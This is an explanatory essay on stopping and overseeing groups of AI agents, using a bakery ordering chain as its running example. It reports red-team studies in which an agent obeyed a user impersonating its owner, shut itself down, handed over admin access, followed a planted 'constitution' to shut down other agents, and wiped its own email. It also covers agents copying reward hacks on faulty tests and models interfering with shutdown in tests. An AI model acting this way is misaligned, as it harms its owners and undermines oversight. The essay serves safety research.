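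The bakery chain has four agents, so its own monitors' errors would halt one of them about once in seven years. With knock-on halts included, one would halt about every 250 days, and making the chain's own monitors more accurate would prevent few of these halts. If every owner halved its monitors' error rate, the total across all owners would fall from ten halts a day to five. Reducing the knock-on effect from 0.9 to 0.5 instead would cut the total to two. A halted agent's software could help by automatically notifying its partners, so that they wait instead of repeating their requests.

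These calculations assume that monitors make mistakes independently, but a shared supplier can make them fail together. On 19 July 2024, for example, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its security software, Falcon, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

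In November 2026 CrowdStrike introduced AI Kill Switch, which works through the Falcon sensor, the program that runs on each machine and that crashed because of the 2024 update. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the product terminates malicious agents in real time and prevents them from running again anywhere in the customer's organisation. The summary of the launch post (CrowdStrike, 2026) is more modest and describes quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment of agents. Before the launch, company representative Shipley had told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike had no kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect.

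Blocking an agent across a whole organisation is useful when someone, or another agent, might restart it on a different machine. But a mistake also does more damage. If the software wrongly classified the bakery's ordering agent as malicious, every branch would lose it. CrowdStrike's release page gives no test results or rate of false halts.

The 2024 outage is only a partial guide to this risk. It came from a defective file that crashed the operating system, not from a wrong judgement about a program, and restarting a blocked agent should be easier than repairing a crashed computer. But the outage showed how quickly one vendor's error can reach millions of machines with different owners. The new switch also has no effect outside the customer's own systems, so the mill's agent would keep running and the 60 tonnes would stay on order.

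### Orders from a false owner

A halt can also be wrong because the person who ordered it had no authority to. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported on six agents that they had run for two weeks with email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher changed their display name on the chat service to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name and refused to comply. The researcher then used the same false name to open a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier suspicion. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner and followed instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

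Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's standing instructions. This would help on the chat service that issued the number, but an agent that also takes orders by email or from other companies' agents needs proof of identity that works across all these channels. Otherwise, a rival bakery could halt a bakery chain's purchases with a message that appeared to come from the chain's manager.

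Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a written "constitution" and keep a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a holiday on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash of the date, it tried to do so. Ash also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

Ash was no better at stopping itself. After one researcher pressed it to leave a chat server, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. It had no way to block incoming messages. In another case, a researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup. The owner could no longer use the agent's email, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the email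 provider's server.

The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities, which a single example can demonstrate, so the study can't show how common such failures are. The agents were also early versions with faulty configurations, and their scheduled jobs, for example, often failed to run. They did resist several attacks. In one case, an agent identified a researcher's request to another agent as manipulation, and the two agents agreed on a safety policy.

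### When each agent leaves the check to another

Even a genuine manager can stop the bakery's purchase only after someone notices the error. The stock agent forecasts 20 tonnes and the ordering agent is buying 200, but comparing the two numbers may not be either agent's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured this effect by giving the same job to one agent or to a team of agents, with one manager and eight programmers. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

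Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. That alone brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

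The most useful remedies gave one agent the job of checking all of the team's work. In one, the manager named a programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any programmer's files. Across the models, the share of cases caught was then 26 points higher than for an ordinary team, roughly matching the single agent. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points and made the results more consistent. Telling all eight agents that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work.

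The result resembles the deaths and delays that occur when everyone present may press a stop button and nobody does. It suggests that the bakery should give one agent or employee both the duty to compare the order with the forecast and the power to halt the ordering agent.

The evidence for that step is indirect, because the experiment measured software repairs, not halts. All the models were Anthropic's, and every team worked for one owner. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, and the missing checks explained less of the difference. A team's behaviour on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour on another.

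### Faults that outlive the agent

Suppose the ordering agent finds it can avoid the chain's spending limit by splitting a large order into small ones. The manager halts the agent, but the split orders remain in a shared log, marked as accepted, where other branches' agents can read them.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a similar situation in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, 94 per cent when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent when they saw only honest work.

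Catching a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents apparently found in the record a working method as well as permission to use it. Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

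Warnings worked much better when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12 per cent. Halting the original cheater after the first round would not have removed the copies its neighbours had already made.

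A restart can help if it also clears the agent's memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. New agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time. For the bakery, this favours starting a new session and removing the split orders from the log before any other agent reads it.

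All of these were programming tasks with a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. A fault of this kind won't necessarily spread among purchasing agents, but the experiments give a good reason to treat a halted agent's output as part of the problem.

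### Learning from being stopped

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests designed to provoke it, but much less often in benign settings. Before these tests, researchers were already studying how to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, considers agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and favouring those that bring more reward. In its example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, because trips outside often end without a reward.

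Whether interruptions teach the robot to stay inside depends on how it updates its estimates. Suppose sorting inside is worth 5 points, carrying from outside is worth 8, and a person interrupts half the trips outside, which makes those trips worth nothing. A method called Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from what the robot actually does next, including what a person forces it to do. Its estimate is half of 8, or 4, which is less than the 5 points for sorting, so the robot stays inside. Another method, Q-learning, bases its estimate on the best action available outside. That estimate is 8, so the robot keeps going out however often people interrupt it.

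An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that a modified form of Sarsa does too. The agent must still complete its task often enough to learn the value of doing so. Safe interruptibility removes one reason for an agent to resist being stopped, but it doesn't guarantee that a stop will work.

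This is harder when several agents are learning, as El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For example, a second robot might be able to wait at the door and stack the boxes, which earns it 10 points if the first robot arrives and nothing if a person has stopped the first robot. Doing other work earns it 6. If people stop the first robot half the time, waiting earns 5 on average, so the second robot learns not to work with the first.

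Q-learning doesn't correct this, because it accounts only for the second robot's own choices, and the interruption happened to another robot. If the second robot can see what the first one does, it can keep separate estimates for the two situations. If it can't, it needs a signal when an interruption occurs so it can discard those rounds. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that discarding them restores the property.

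These proofs don't apply directly to the bakery's agents, because such agents usually run on models whose internal settings stay fixed during use, and they adapt mainly through notes and records. A similar effect is still possible. If the mill's agent records which buyers fail to complete their orders, it could demand larger deposits from the bakery after several safety halts there. Notice of each halt would let the mill's agent disregard those orders, though the bakery might not want to tell a supplier how often its agents go wrong.

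### Halting whole populations

Of the main proposals for controlling large groups of agents, only those for trading agents include a test, and that test is a simulation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for agents that trade securities. None describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven have published code, and none of that code includes a stop-loss or position limit enforced outside the model.

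That matters when the model's judgement has failed. All three models in the study sold an entire holding after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule for pausing trading in a single stock, did not pause trading in any of 300 runs. This may be partly because the rule waits fifteen seconds before a pause, and the agents' sales arrived almost together. In another simulation, with no fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

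Two controls outside the model, an automatic freeze on orders and a cap on losses, removed both effects. The result held in 15 variations of the simulation, but real markets contain traders that the simulation can't reproduce. The lack of controls in the published code is also limited evidence about commercial products, because none of that code can send an order to a market, and an American broker that received such orders would have to apply its own limits under Rule 15c3-5.

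Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers in several tiers for agents outside finance. They assume a controlled online market in which every agent has a verified identity tied to a legal owner. A breaker might respond to a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or to one group taking an unusual share of computing power. The mildest response would slow particular agents or raise the price of their transactions. The strongest would pause all "non-essential" activity. Full operation would then resume only after staff had analysed and classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

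The tiers allow a selective response, and the restart rule is stricter than OpenAI's practice in July 2026, when tests resumed before anyone understood the problem. But the proposal sets no thresholds. A breaker that counts transactions could trip by mistake in the week before Christmas, when every bakery may order extra flour. Slowing the bakeries' agents by a few minutes would do little harm, but pausing them completely could leave shops without bread, unless someone had decided beforehand that flour was essential.

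Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the details of monitoring so that the agents couldn't exploit them. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which may tempt traders to sell before a halt. Secrecy would reduce that temptation but make it harder for the bakery to prepare for a halt. A trial could compare the two approaches, but Tomašev and colleagues report none.

A breaker also needs an operator with authority over everyone in the market. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, sorts arrangements by how much authority the parties share. The bakery's own four agents are under "singular governance", so the chain can stop all of them. If the bakery, the mill and the box maker joined a marketplace with common rules, they would be under "federated governance", and the rules could let the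 marketplace hold a disputed order. Agents dealing with each other on the open internet have no central authority over them.

The framework brings together existing knowledge and does not test particular controls. Its main use is to show an owner where its power to act ends, but it also identifies risks that no existing organisation can deal with. The bakery's case is easier to deal with because the chain and its suppliers know one another. Their contracts could include an emergency telephone number, a period in which either side may cancel an agent's order, and a rule that silence doesn't count as acceptance.
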